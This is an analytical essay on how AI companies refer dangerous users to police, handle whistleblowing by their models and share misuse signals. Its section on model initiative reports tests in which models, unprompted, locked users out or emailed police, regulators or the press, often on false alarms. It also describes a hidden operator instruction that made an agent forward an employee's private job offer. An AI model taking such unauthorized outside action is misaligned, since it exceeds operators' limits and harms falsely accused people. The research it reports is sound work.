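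OpenAI's statement that it would now report the killer was made with hindsight, so it isn't enough to judge the new rule. We also need to know how many harmless users the rule would lead OpenAI to report, and the letter gives no estimate. O'Leary wrote on February 26 that OpenAI had begun refining the criteria with experts "several months ago", so the work seems to have started before the attack. A company that loosens its criteria should apply them to recent bans as well as new flags. OpenAI might have found this account in time if it had done so before February, but the letter doesn't mention such a search.

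A referral might not have prevented the attack. Police had already visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns, and had once taken guns away and later returned them. But OpenAI didn't know this history, and a referral would have told the police about the chats, which they could have combined with what they already knew. A chat about shooting people is far more alarming when it comes from a home with that history.

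The courts may decide whether OpenAI had a legal duty to act. Thirty new plaintiffs, including teachers and students at the school, brought the number of claims against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, to 37, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province then sued OpenAI too, over the failure to notify the authorities, according to Moon's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

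The families sued in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. In September OpenAI asked the court to dismiss dozens of the cases. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the company argued they belong in British Columbia because they involve the province's policing, mental health care, gun rules and schools. This suggests that OpenAI's defence is likely to be that several institutions had a chance to stop the attack. A ruling on where to hold the trial would not settle whether an AI company has to report a dangerous user.

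### More than 200 referrals in three months

*Community safety report and new protections for teens* (OpenAI, October 30, 2026) gives OpenAI's first count of referrals, more than 200 in the third quarter. OpenAI had over 900 million weekly users, according to its *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), so that is roughly one referral for every 4.5 million users.

The number is hard to interpret. Bot Mutiny noted that OpenAI gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so we can't tell whether the new criteria produced more referrals. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, reports that the post also omits which countries received the referrals and how many concerned a specific victim. OpenAI has promised a fuller report in early 2027 but hasn't committed to publishing outcomes.

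Referrals are separate from the requests that police send to OpenAI. The company received 794 government requests for user data in the first half of 2026, up from 309 in the previous six months. It doesn't disclose data in response to every request. In the second half of 2025, it did so for one of the ten emergency requests it received. Nobody outside the company asks for a referral, so the company's own review is the only check before the police learn a user's name.

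OpenAI wrote that its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news stories as evidence. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other was about a farmer in Espírito Santo, Brazil, accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. Rijo takes these details from a Kyrgyz news site that cites the BBC.

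The man was released on August 13 after 54 days in custody, but had to wear an electronic tag and stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is innocent. The referral may have saved a child's life if the accusation is true, but if it is false, a man lost nearly two months of freedom because of what he typed to a chatbot. The case can't yet show that referrals work. It also can't be one of the 200, because he must have been arrested around June 20, before the third quarter began.

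His lawyer objects that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. If that is right, it's a serious flaw. A sentence such as "then I would wait for him by the gate" reads differently if the model had offered to write a thriller with him than if he had raised the subject himself. The provider also has a conflict of interest, since the replies might show that its model encouraged the plan. It should send both sides of the conversation whenever the law allows.

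### What other companies promise

Google, Meta and Anthropic describe their rules in much less detail than OpenAI does. Under its policy on government requests, Google may give information to an agency if it reasonably believes this can prevent someone from dying or suffering serious physical harm. Its examples include school shootings and suicide prevention. Meta states in its rules on violent posts that it works with the police when it sees a genuine risk of physical harm or a direct threat to public safety. Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to disclose data when it decides this is necessary to protect the health and safety of the user or anyone else.

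None of these three requires the danger to be imminent, so on paper all are broader than OpenAI's rule. But Google and Anthropic say only that they *may* disclose information, which leaves them free to do nothing, whereas OpenAI says it notifies the police when a case meets its test. A user can't predict from any of these policies what would happen to a particular conversation, and a victim's family couldn't easily show that the company had broken its own rule.

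The companies also differ on suicide. Google's and Anthropic's wording covers danger to the user, while OpenAI's rule on police referrals covers harm to others. In September 2025, Altman said it "may be very reasonable for us to call authorities" in some cases, ConsumerAffairs reported. OpenAI said that month that it would contact the authorities if a teenager was in imminent danger of suicide and it couldn't reach the parents.

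### The duty to warn

Therapists have faced the same choice for decades. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told his therapist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist told the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody told Tarasoff, and two months later he killed her. In 1976 California's highest court ruled that a therapist who finds, or should have found, that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect the victim.

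An AI company's duty to warn a potential victim should start only once a trained person has read the conversation and found the threat credible, not with an automated flag alone. People who want companies to report more can argue that a company that knows what a therapist would know should have the same duty. The potential victim doesn't know about the conversation, and a warning takes the company very little effort. But a therapist has met the patient, knows the history and can ask another question, while a reviewer at an AI company sees text from a stranger who may be writing a novel.

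Tarasoff's death also shows that telling the police may not be enough. California law now protects therapists from liability if they make reasonable efforts to warn both the victim and the police. An AI provider will often be unable to identify or contact the victim. But it knows whom to warn when a woman reports that a user is threatening her, as Jane Doe did in the stalking case.

In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), Canada's highest court considered when a danger to the public can override lawyer-client confidentiality. It asked whether the risk to an identifiable person or group was clear, whether it was a risk of death or serious injury, and whether it was imminent. The court said a threat could be imminent even if the person vowed to carry it out three years later, on leaving prison, provided that the threat was detailed and convincing enough. By that standard, the eight-month gap between the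 chats and the killings in the Tumbler Ridge case wouldn't by itself have ruled out a report. The decision would have depended on how convincing the chats were, and the public hasn't seen them.

### What too many reports would do

Most people who write about violence never commit any, and a false report can do far more harm than a mistaken ban. A visit from armed officers is frightening and occasionally ends in a death, especially when the person is mentally ill. An employer or a family court may learn of the visit. Someone could also steal a password and type threats into the victim's account to get the police sent to her home. In some countries the police themselves are a danger, for example to a dissident who writes angrily about the government, so a provider shouldn't apply the same referral rules in every country.

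Some people in distress would also keep quiet if they believed that a dark remark could bring the police. More than a million people discuss suicide with ChatGPT every week, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, and many of them may have told nobody else. If they kept quiet, the model could not calm them down or persuade them to call a helpline. The same applies to a man frightened by his own thoughts of hurting his wife.

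There is some evidence for this effect among therapists' patients. *Doing Their Duty* (Griffin Edwards, 2014) compared US states that did and didn't require therapists to warn potential victims, and estimated that the requirement raised homicides by about 5%. This may be because patients hid their plans or therapists avoided dangerous patients. The estimate is uncertain, because states differ in many other ways and few killers are in therapy, but it is still a good reason not to assume that a stricter duty saves lives.

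The risk of lawsuits pushes companies toward reporting. A family can sue over a murder that a provider failed to report, but an innocent person who gets a police visit may never learn who reported them. A cautious legal department would therefore report almost anything.

### What happened when banks had to report suspicions

US banks show where that incentive can lead. They must file a suspicious activity report when they know or suspect that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves a crime. The law protects them from lawsuits by customers they report and punishes them if they fail to file. They also can't tell the customer about the report, so the customer can't correct a mistake.

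Banks and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, according to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes office. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, surveyed 19 firms in 2018 and found that the police followed up on a median of about 4% of reports. The institute wants lighter rules, and its figure doesn't count reports that investigators found by searching the database and used without contacting the bank.

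Official figures on use look better. FinCEN has reported that about 16% of the FBI's active investigations had a link to the reports that banks file under the same law, which include routine reports of large cash payments. Both figures can be true, because a big database can help with many investigations even if most of its reports never help with any.

The economist Előd Takáts explained in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) how high fines can make such a system worse. A bank that fears a fine for every missed crime reports every slightly odd payment. The police then can't tell from the reports which cases the bank found worrying, although the bank often knows. Based on his model, Takáts recommends smaller fines and a fee for each report, so that a bank would report only when it thought the case was worth the fee. US regulators moved slightly in this direction in October 2025, when they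 told banks that not every decision against filing a report has to be documented.

Excess reports about violence would do more damage than excess reports about financial crime. Police have to respond promptly to a warning about a school shooting, whereas a weak bank report can sit unread in a database. If police received thousands of such warnings a day, they would either drop other work or start ignoring the warnings. OpenAI's 200 referrals a quarter are far below that, but a law that fined AI companies for every missed attacker and protected them whenever they reported could bring the number much closer.

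### Choosing a threshold

To choose a threshold, a provider should look at what each additional group of referrals would achieve. In an invented example, reviewers sort a year's worrying cases by the strength of the evidence:

| Evidence (invented example) | Cases | People planning an attack | Police visits per planned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 200 | 40 | 5 |
| Moderate | 2,000 | 20 | 100 |
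| Weak | 20,000 | 10 | 2,000 |

If the provider reports the strong and moderate cases together, the police make about 37 visits for each planned attack. Among the moderate cases alone, they need 100 visits to find each attacker, so the average makes those cases look better than they are. If a visit takes ten hours of police time, finding one attacker among the moderate cases takes 1,000 hours and means visiting 99 innocent people. Many people would accept this to prevent a massacre. Far fewer would accept the 20,000 hours and visits to 1,999 innocent people needed to find each attacker among the weak cases.

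The police can improve these odds by checking their own records before visiting anyone. Suppose they check the 2,000 moderate cases and find a warning sign, such as a seized gun or an earlier threat, for 15 of the 20 attackers and 5% of the innocent people. They would then visit 114 people, including the 15 attackers, or fewer than eight people for each attacker found. They would miss the other five attackers. They would also hold the names of nearly 1,900 people with no warning sign, which they should have to delete after a fixed time.

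The best argument for a lower threshold than OpenAI used in June 2025 is that neither the provider nor the police can judge the danger well alone. The provider knows what the user wrote, and the police may know whether he has a gun. A provider could report moderate cases to a specialist police team that has agreed to check records first, and save urgent calls for cases where someone may be hurt within days. Where no such team exists, it should report only the strong cases.

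A referral should help the police reach their own judgement. It should include the relevant conversation, the reasons the reviewer thought the threat was credible, and any evidence that it isn't, such as a remark that the user is writing a screenplay. The provider should also say how sure it is that it has identified the right person, since a family may share an account. Two reviewers should approve the referral before the provider sends it, unless waiting for the second would put someone in danger.

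A relative can sometimes help more than the police can. Constantin reported that since July 2026, OpenAI has alerted parents if it deactivates their teenager's linked account over violence. OpenAI has also announced plans to let adults name a trusted contact, whom it could notify when the adult may need support. A parent can lock up a gun the same evening, without anyone getting a police record. But a parent may also be the intended victim or may make matters worse, so a reviewer should check what the teenager has written about the family before sending an alert. Parents who receive OpenAI's alerts about acute distress learn only what they need to keep the teenager safe and can't read the chats.

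The provider should also correct mistaken referrals. If it later learns that someone else made the threats using a stolen login, or that the user really was writing a screenplay, it should tell everyone who received the referral. Otherwise, the police may keep the original warning on file and treat the next complaint about the same person as a second sign of danger.

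## What may the model do on its own initiative?

The police referrals described so far came from a company's staff, after a review. But a model that can send email could contact the police, a regulator or a newspaper without anyone's approval. For now, models should be free to refuse and to raise concerns, but should report suspicions only to people who have agreed to read them. That rule is hardest to defend when the operator is the wrongdoer.

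### Safeguards and choices

When a fraud check stops a fake bank email, software outside the model blocks it using a threshold that people set. If no check fires and the model itself refuses to imitate a bank, the refusal comes from its training and the conversation so far. "Choice" is a convenient word for this refusal, but the provider is still responsible for it because the provider trained the model.

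A misuse check records a score and a version number, but a model's own refusal usually appears as ordinary text. An operator that counts only flags may never learn that one customer asked for 30 fake emails and the model refused each time.

The model has options besides refusing. Suppose a medical supplier builds a bookkeeping agent on a provider's model, and the agent finds invoices that charge a hospital for goods nobody seems to have delivered.

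| Option | What the agent does | If the suspicion is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decline | Refuses to enter the invoices | A clerk enters them herself |
| Voice a concern | Asks the clerk for the delivery records | She spends a few minutes finding them |
| Stop a task | Leaves the month's accounts half done | The supplier may pay its staff late |
| End the chat | Closes the conversation | The clerk has to start again |
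| Alert the operator | Sends a note to the supplier's compliance officer | An employee may face an internal inquiry |
| Contact an outsider | Emails the hospital or the police | The supplier may lose its largest customer |

### What the developers' rules allow

*Claude's Constitution* sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, and Anthropic calls it the final authority on the subject. It covers the company's general-access models but not some specialised ones, and Anthropic warns that training doesn't always produce the behaviour the document describes.

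Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) considers a case much like the supplier's, in which Claude discovers during a task that an operator is running a huge fraud. Anthropic generally wants Claude to raise concerns, ask questions or decline rather than intervene alone. Ideally, Claude should object before starting a task, as a surgeon with doubts should refuse an operation rather than abandon it halfway. Claude can act as a conscientious objector, even towards Anthropic, but it may not lie, sabotage the work or secretly do it badly.

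That text leaves a little room for independent action when the evidence is overwhelming and the stakes are extremely high. A stricter version on Anthropic's website in early 2026 told Claude to more or less rule out unauthorised whistleblowing for now, though it let Claude use a reporting channel that someone with the authority to do so had approved.

Anthropic also doesn't ask Claude to look for crimes. Claude must never help anyone build a biological weapon, but this rule doesn't require it to stop others from building one. Anthropic tells Claude that it isn't the last line of defence, because the company and its operators have their own safeguards.

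OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, its formal framework for model behavior, which the company discussed in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Models are supposed to follow OpenAI's instructions first, then the developer's, then the user's, although a developer can't order a model to harm a user. OpenAI doesn't want its models to pursue its mission of benefiting humanity on their own initiative, according to *OpenAI just wrote the constitution for every AI that will ever exist*, a post on a site for programmers. In late 2025, the Spec listed whistleblowing among the goals a model must not adopt for itself. An OpenAI model that found the supplier's invoices could still question the clerk or refuse to enter them.

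In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models but had not yet used it in training. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Declining or stopping would be consistent with these priorities, but emailing a regulator uninvited would fit poorly with them.

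The three companies therefore want roughly the same behaviour today. Anthropic is the most explicit that this may change, and it expects to give Claude more freedom as tools for verifying facts and consulting people improve. OpenAI's wording suggests that enforcing the law isn't the model's job.

### When Claude ends a conversation

Since August 2025, some Claude models have been able to end a chat themselves. Anthropic introduced the feature with Opus 4 and 4.1 as part of its research into whether models might have welfare that deserves protection. Claude may use it only as a last resort, after several refusals and attempts to redirect the user have failed. It must not end the chat if the user seems at risk of harming themselves or someone else.

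Since November 12, 2026, Anthropic's usage policy has also banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. Goa (2026) reports in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* that the ban doesn't cover ordinary frustration, dark fiction or research, and that Anthropic enforces it through Claude's ability to end chats. Anthropic expected the vast majority of users would never see Claude end a chat, but Goa found no published figures on how often it happens.

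Claude's ability to end a chat does little against misuse, and Anthropic didn't design it for that. When Anthropic introduced the feature, a user whose chat had ended could immediately open a new one or edit an earlier message. OpenAI's system may end a ChatGPT conversation because the user seems fixated on hurting someone, while Claude is supposed to keep talking to such a user. Continuing is the better default for a model acting alone, because there may be no one else trying to calm the user down, and Anthropic's checks can still flag the conversation for a reviewer.

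### Do models contact outsiders?

In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4 sometimes took drastic action in tests. When it had command-line access, evidence of serious wrongdoing and instructions to "take initiative", it might lock users out of their systems or email the police and the press. The developer Theo Browne then built SnitchBench to test whether other companies' models did the same. In *How often do LLMs snitch?*, Willison (2025) thought the results helped show that the problem was less specific to Claude than people had assumed.

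Later that year, Agrawal and colleagues used a set of scenarios called WhistleBench to examine what makes the behaviour more likely. Models reported more often when their instructions urged them to act morally, and less often when the task was more complex or when they had more tools and a detailed procedure to follow. An operator can therefore change the reporting rate considerably without changing the model.

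In *ToolAlignBench*, Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026) ran a larger test on 12 mostly small models. They wrote 128 scenarios with the help of an AI model, covering fields such as finance, aviation and health care. In half of them, confidential company documents revealed serious violations, such as $847 million of improperly recorded revenue and a decision to delete the original records. The other half looked similar but contained nothing wrong. Each model had to summarise the documents and write an internal log, and it went through each scenario five times. It also had tools to send email and to export, change or delete files.

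| Model | Emailed an outsider | Emailed someone inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B (Google) | 26.4% | 51.7% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 14.4% | 35.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite (Google) | 14.4% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5-nano (OpenAI) | 0.6% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5-mini (OpenAI) | 0.3% | 0.5% |

These rates cover all the scenarios, including the harmless ones. When the documents revealed wrongdoing, Gemma emailed outsiders 43.4% of the time. Its overall rate implies that it did so about 9% of the time when nothing was wrong. Keluskar and colleagues think OpenAI's models scored so low partly because the company trains them to put an operator's instructions ahead of what they read in documents.

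The researchers also tested copies of four models that other developers had modified to remove their tendency to refuse harmful requests. In the wrongdoing scenarios, outside contact fell from 27.5% to 0.3% for Mistral's model and from 43.4% to 6.9% for Gemma, but it barely changed for a Llama model. So the training that makes some models refuse harmful requests probably also makes them report people.

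The false alarms matter more than their low rate suggests. On average, the 12 models sent an outside email in 13.0% of runs with wrongdoing and 2.8% of runs without it. Because half the test scenarios contained wrongdoing, about 82% of those emails concerned a real violation. If only one in 100 sets of company documents showed wrongdoing, the models would send 130 justified emails and about 2,770 unjustified ones for every 100,000 sets, so fewer than 5% of the emails would concern a real violation.

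In *AI Snitches Get Glitches*, Jeong, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested ten stronger models in 330 fictional workplaces at companies, schools and police forces. Each agent had to summarise ten documents and had a contact list and an email tool. The scenarios ranged from a company playing down battery fires to an employee looking for another job. Nobody told the agents to report anything, but six of the ten models sometimes did. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 reported in a small share of scenarios, the Chinese model GLM 5.1 in more than 35%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in more than 90%. GPT 5.4 and Grok 4.3 were among the four that didn't report anything.

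The figure for Gemini is uncertain. The paper's summary gives a range of "at least 3–30%" for several models, including Gemini, and the researchers counted some saved files, as well as emails, as reports. They also found that some of Gemini's reports accused the employer. When the model inferred that an organisation was spying on its staff, it sometimes emailed a regulator.

None of these tests can show how often models report people in real workplaces. The researchers planted the evidence, so it was much clearer and more common than in an ordinary inbox. Their instructions may also have encouraged initiative. Keluskar and colleagues told the models that nobody would monitor their outputs and that they could decide how to use their tools, while Jeong and colleagues told theirs to act according to their values. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Neither study included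 the strongest models of late 2026, which may behave better or worse.

The tests show that some models given an email tool and loose instructions will use the tool in ways the operator never asked for. The simplest precaution is to limit the tool. A bookkeeping agent doesn't need to email anyone outside the company, and if it can't, a mistaken accusation stays inside the company.

### Should a model ever report someone?

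The best argument for letting a model report is that it may be the only witness. If the supplier's agent does the accounts overnight, no human bookkeeper sees the false invoices. A company that replaces its bookkeepers with agents also removes the people who might have gone to the police. Refusing to help doesn't solve this, because the supplier can switch to another model. Voicing a concern to a fraudster only warns him. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that whistleblowing is a kind of rule-breaking that society relies on, and that the law should protect it in artificial agents and perhaps even require it.

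The main objection is that the model often knows too little. The hospital may have collected the goods itself, or the supplier's auditors may already be investigating. A human employee could ask a colleague or think about it for a week, but Anthropic points out that Claude often can't do either. Anthropic also worries that a series of plausible reasoning steps can lead a model to a conclusion that would be harmful to act on.

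A rival could exploit this by emailing forged invoices to the supplier, waiting for the agent to read them, and letting it make the accusation. The rival would never have to sign a false statement, and the accusation would seem to come from inside the company.

A model can also repeat the same mistake across many cases. Suppose 5,000 suppliers use accounting software that prints the wrong delivery dates. A model that misreads those dates could accuse all 5,000 companies in a night, while a bookkeeper who made the same mistake would accuse only one.

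The law doesn't settle who would be liable for those accusations. The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report violations through the proper channels. Slavkovik and colleagues ask whether it also protects a person who sets up software to do the reporting, and who is liable if the software is wrong. A supplier that lost its largest customer over such an accusation might sue the provider, the operator or the engineer who gave the agent an email account.

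A model shouldn't contact outsiders on its own until its false alarms are much rarer and someone is clearly responsible for them. The law protects human whistleblowers even though they also lack context and make mistakes. Unlike a model, however, a person who reports an employer usually risks a job and a reputation, which discourages careless accusations, and an investigator can question that person afterwards.

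### An internal channel, and who controls it

A middle course is for the model to send its suspicion to a person whose job is to read such reports. The supplier's agent could write to the compliance officer, list the invoice numbers, explain what looks wrong, and say what would clear it up, such as a signed delivery note. Nothing else would happen until she had read it. False alarms would then be tolerable, because 2,770 unjustified notes per 100,000 sets of documents would take up some of compliance officers' time, while the same number of emails to the police would do serious damage.

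A model may email outsiders even when it can report to someone inside the organization. Gemma emailed insiders in about half its runs and outsiders in a quarter of them. The WhistleBench results suggest that a clear procedure would help, so the operator should tell the agent which channel to use and should block the others.

The channel works if a dishonest clerk invented the invoices. If the supplier's owner invented them and reads the reports, he can delete the note and tell the agent to ignore such invoices. Employees face the same problem. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the legal scholar Orly Lobel's view that employees should report internally first but may reasonably report outside the company if it doesn't respond.

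Slavkovik and colleagues adapt this idea for machines. In their proposal, a report goes first to the company's compliance staff, then to an independent auditor, and finally to a regulator. An urgent case can skip the first step. The institution that receives the report checks whether the evidence supports it before treating it as protected whistleblowing. Slavkovik and colleagues would reserve this process for wrongdoing by the company that makes or deploys the system, and would treat a report about a private user as a breach of confidentiality that needs its own justification.

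For the gravest harms, the provider could take the auditor's role. Its reviewers already read flagged conversations, and they could treat a model's alert as another flag. If they confirmed it, the company could decide whether to tell the police. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff made this decision about two threats of violence in 2026. The operator's contract should state that such alerts exist and what they cover.

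But the provider earns money from the operator, so it has a reason to ignore misuse, and honest customers won't want a supplier's staff reading their accounts. An outside auditor paid from a common fund would be more independent, but no such body exists yet for AI agents. Keeping models from contacting outsiders therefore means that a fraud run by the operator may well go unreported, which would hurt people like the hospital's patients.

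An operator can also use the channel against its own staff. Jeong and colleagues used an AI model to rewrite their agent's instructions for less than $12, and nearly all the models they tested then reported people in more than 75% of scenarios. The scenarios included job hunting, religion and political views. In a demonstration with Claude Cowork, Anthropic's office agent, they played a doctoral student who asked for a summary of his tasks. A hidden instruction from his supervisor made the agent forward the summary. The agent passed on a job offer it had found in his files and presented it as something to discuss for the sake of his career.

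Providers should therefore limit what an operator's channel may collect. It can reasonably cover fraud, safety hazards and stolen passwords, but not an employee's job applications or religion. Staff should know about the channel before they start using the agent, and anyone the agent reports should see the report once an investigation no longer requires secrecy.

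## What should be shared with other companies and the public?

A company can ban a user only from its own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes finding more and more offenders who used several AI models. One was a probably Russian influence operation that returned to ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other video models. If the thief in the bank email case loses his account, he can take the same request to a competitor that knows nothing about him.

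Providers can make misuse harder by telling each other what they know, but sharing a mistaken finding exposes an innocent person to suspicion at other companies. Providers should share methods and technical traces widely, but account details only after a reviewer has confirmed serious misuse. The recipient should treat those details as a reason to investigate, not to ban.

### From methods to names

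Suppose a reviewer has confirmed that the user who asked for the bank email is a thief. The provider could share five kinds of information about him, listed here from least to most intrusive.

| Information | What another company can do with it | Whom a mistake would hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Method: thieves pose as security trainers | Test whether its own checks catch the trick | Real trainers, if the checks become stricter |
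| Indicator: the web address of his fake sign-in page | Search its records and block the address | The owner of a website he hacked |
| Content fingerprint: the hash of an image in the email | Find exact copies | Anyone who has the image for an innocent reason |
| Account identifier: his email address | Find his accounts on its own service | Someone whose email account he stole |
| Name | Look for him under new email addresses | Other people with the same name |

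A company can help others by describing misuse methods without identifying anyone. In June 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of the activity of 832 accounts that it had banned for hacking-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used AI to build attack tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Anthropic concluded that the most dangerous attackers stood out by how they coordinated AI systems, not by their technical skill, and it updated its checks accordingly. The sample includes only people Anthropic caught, so it may be missing the methods that work best against its checks.

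An indicator is a technical trace of an attacker that others can search for, and a single one can reveal a whole network. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes about 70 fake news websites that looked like independent local newsrooms. A shared hosting identifier tied them to one account. Anthropic published the identifier and a sample of the sites so other companies could act against them.

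Indicators can also go out of date quickly. One espionage group in the same report had AI agents check whether security products had detected its malware, and then rebuild it until they no longer detected it. A fingerprint of the old version would soon have matched nothing. Network addresses can also be shared by attackers and honest users. Anthropic saw two linked surveillance operations use the same server of a commercial VPN, a service that hides where its customers are. Blocking that server would probably have blocked honest customers too.

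Account identifiers can point to the victim instead of the attacker. A French-speaking hacker used stolen API keys to run a campaign against European political parties, and mixed his traffic with that of the keys' owners. If Anthropic had shared the owners' details as the attacker's, it would have accused his victims.

Sharing names requires the most caution. Anthropic withheld them in five cases of possible biological misuse because the people involved were working scientists, and it did not assert that they intended harm. It named some companies, including the French advertising agency it linked to the fake news sites. A company can usually defend itself in public more easily than a scientist can, but its employees may suffer for something they knew nothing about.

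### A missile programme, from detection to sharing

Anthropic's report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, a group in northern Yemen was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 km, and another set of missiles. The group used Claude in place of software engineers to develop guidance software. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but missed others because the group hid its purpose and spread the work over many sessions. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong.

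Anthropic found the group through its own investigations. It banned the accounts and shared threat information with "public- and private-sector partners", but it didn't name the partners or describe what they received. We can't tell whether a government, another AI company or both got the information, or whether anyone acted on it. Although naming a partner might show the group who was watching it, Anthropic could have said what kind of organisation received the information and whether it replied.

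The ban also came too late to stop the group from building a simulation toolkit that works offline without Claude. Anthropic writes of its weapons cases in general that banning the accounts "shut down the whole operation", but that is too strong here, because the group lost only Claude's further help and kept what it had already built.

In another case, a consultant, probably based in Mali's capital, used Claude to build a surveillance system for the country's intelligence service. The system monitors about 25 million SIM cards and runs on local computers with a local AI model. Anthropic banned the consultant but acknowledged that this did not affect the deployed system. Its account doesn't mention sharing information with partners. Telling the national authorities would have been pointless, since they were apparently the customer. Publishing the case at least gave journalists, human rights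 groups and the people under surveillance a chance to learn about it.

A public report can show how an influence campaign misleads people, as OpenAI's did when it exposed a Russian campaign in August 2026. The banned accounts promoted the "International Burke Institute", supposedly a group of experts based in Israel. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One had the name and photo of an Australian food scientist, whom the site presented as an expert on migration.

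OpenAI's models had not produced the website's articles, so the ban could not remove them. The ban also left the campaign's Telegram channels in place, which generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI's report doesn't mention sharing indicators privately, but it names the institute and some of the channels. That is enough for Telegram to investigate, for a journalist to avoid citing the institute, and for a scholar to discover that someone has misused her name.

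OpenAI also handled one uncertainty well. It found signs that a few real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences, but it couldn't determine how they were connected to the Russian operators. It said so and didn't name them.

Providers can also learn about misuse from outsiders. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, tipped off Anthropic about a propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic, and Anthropic removed the account behind it. Researchers like these can see what a campaign broadcasts, and the provider can then identify who wrote it.

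### Who shares with whom?

The main channel between AI companies is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its members signed a voluntary sharing agreement in March 2025, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Its pilot includes the four founders, Amazon and Meta. They can share information about weaknesses in models, threats to models, and model abilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use the information only to improve safety and security.

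The Frontier Model Forum kept the agreement narrow so that specialists would receive information they could act on. It therefore doesn't seem to cover the bank email thief, who neither attacked a model nor threatened a catastrophe. It also doesn't reach developers outside the group, and one reseller in Anthropic's biology cases took requests that Claude had refused and sent them to models with looser safeguards. The Forum's *Progress Update* announced plans to include other frontier companies.

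According to the update, members have shared information about security flaws and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. The Forum reports that this led to improvements at member companies, but it gives no numbers or specific cases, so outsiders can't verify the claim.

Government channels mostly protect AI systems from attack. In January 2025, CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, published a playbook for voluntarily sharing information about threats to AI (CISA, 2025). The NSA, the US electronic intelligence agency, has an AI Security Center that works to defend the nation's AI. Either agency could help a provider whose model someone is trying to steal, or whose customers have lost their API keys, but they are less suited to reports about a user who writes fake bank emails.

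In 2025 the White House called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI centre and the White House's cyber office were supposed to set it up. In February 2026 officials were still discussing it with industry, and a senior CISA official knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

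### What Lantern's signals have led to

The best evidence that sharing works comes from child safety. Since 2023 the Tech Coalition, an industry group, has run a programme called Lantern in which companies share signs of child sexual exploitation. By the end of 2025, 28 technology companies and three financial institutions were taking part, according to the group's *Lantern transparency report 2025*. Participants include Meta, Microsoft, Discord, Roblox and the payment company Block.

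They shared 983,602 signals in 2025. About 96% were web addresses or content fingerprints, and fewer than 1% contained account information. But the account signals can be the most useful. After a police request, Meta investigated a man who was sharing abuse material and trying to pay for access to children. The signals Meta shared helped Block find 18 accounts on its payment service, Cash App, that it suspected of buying or selling such material. Block closed them, and Microsoft took action against several Xbox accounts. The police later confirmed that Meta's information contributed to an investigation that led to several arrests.

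Block would have struggled to spot those payments on its own, because a payment for abuse material can look like any other small transfer. Meta couldn't see the Cash App accounts. Similarly, a bank might recognise the account that receives money sent in response to a fake email, while the AI provider knows who wrote the email.

The yearly totals are harder to interpret. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024* gives much higher figures for accounts and web addresses than the 2025 report does.

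| Action by companies that received signals | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 102,082 | 31,504 |
| Web addresses | 135,077 | 27,646 |
| Pieces of content | 7,048 | 17,778 |

These actions are in addition to those the original company took. The number of accounts fell by about 69%, although more companies participated actively and companies shared more signals. The Tech Coalition attributes changes between years partly to how companies process signals and count results. Reporting is voluntary, so the true figures may be higher. Companies also shared less account information than the year before, and some signals concerned old activity that the recipients had already dealt with. The number of signals is therefore a poor measure of success.

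Lantern's rules limit the harm from mistakes. A company that receives a signal has to review it, and may act only if it finds a violation of its own rules. When the suspected offender is a child, companies take extra care and may send the signal only to the company directly concerned. They also agree not to accept signals directly from governments, and to disclose within 14 days any government attempt to gain access, according to BSR, a consultancy that assessed the programme's effect on human rights.

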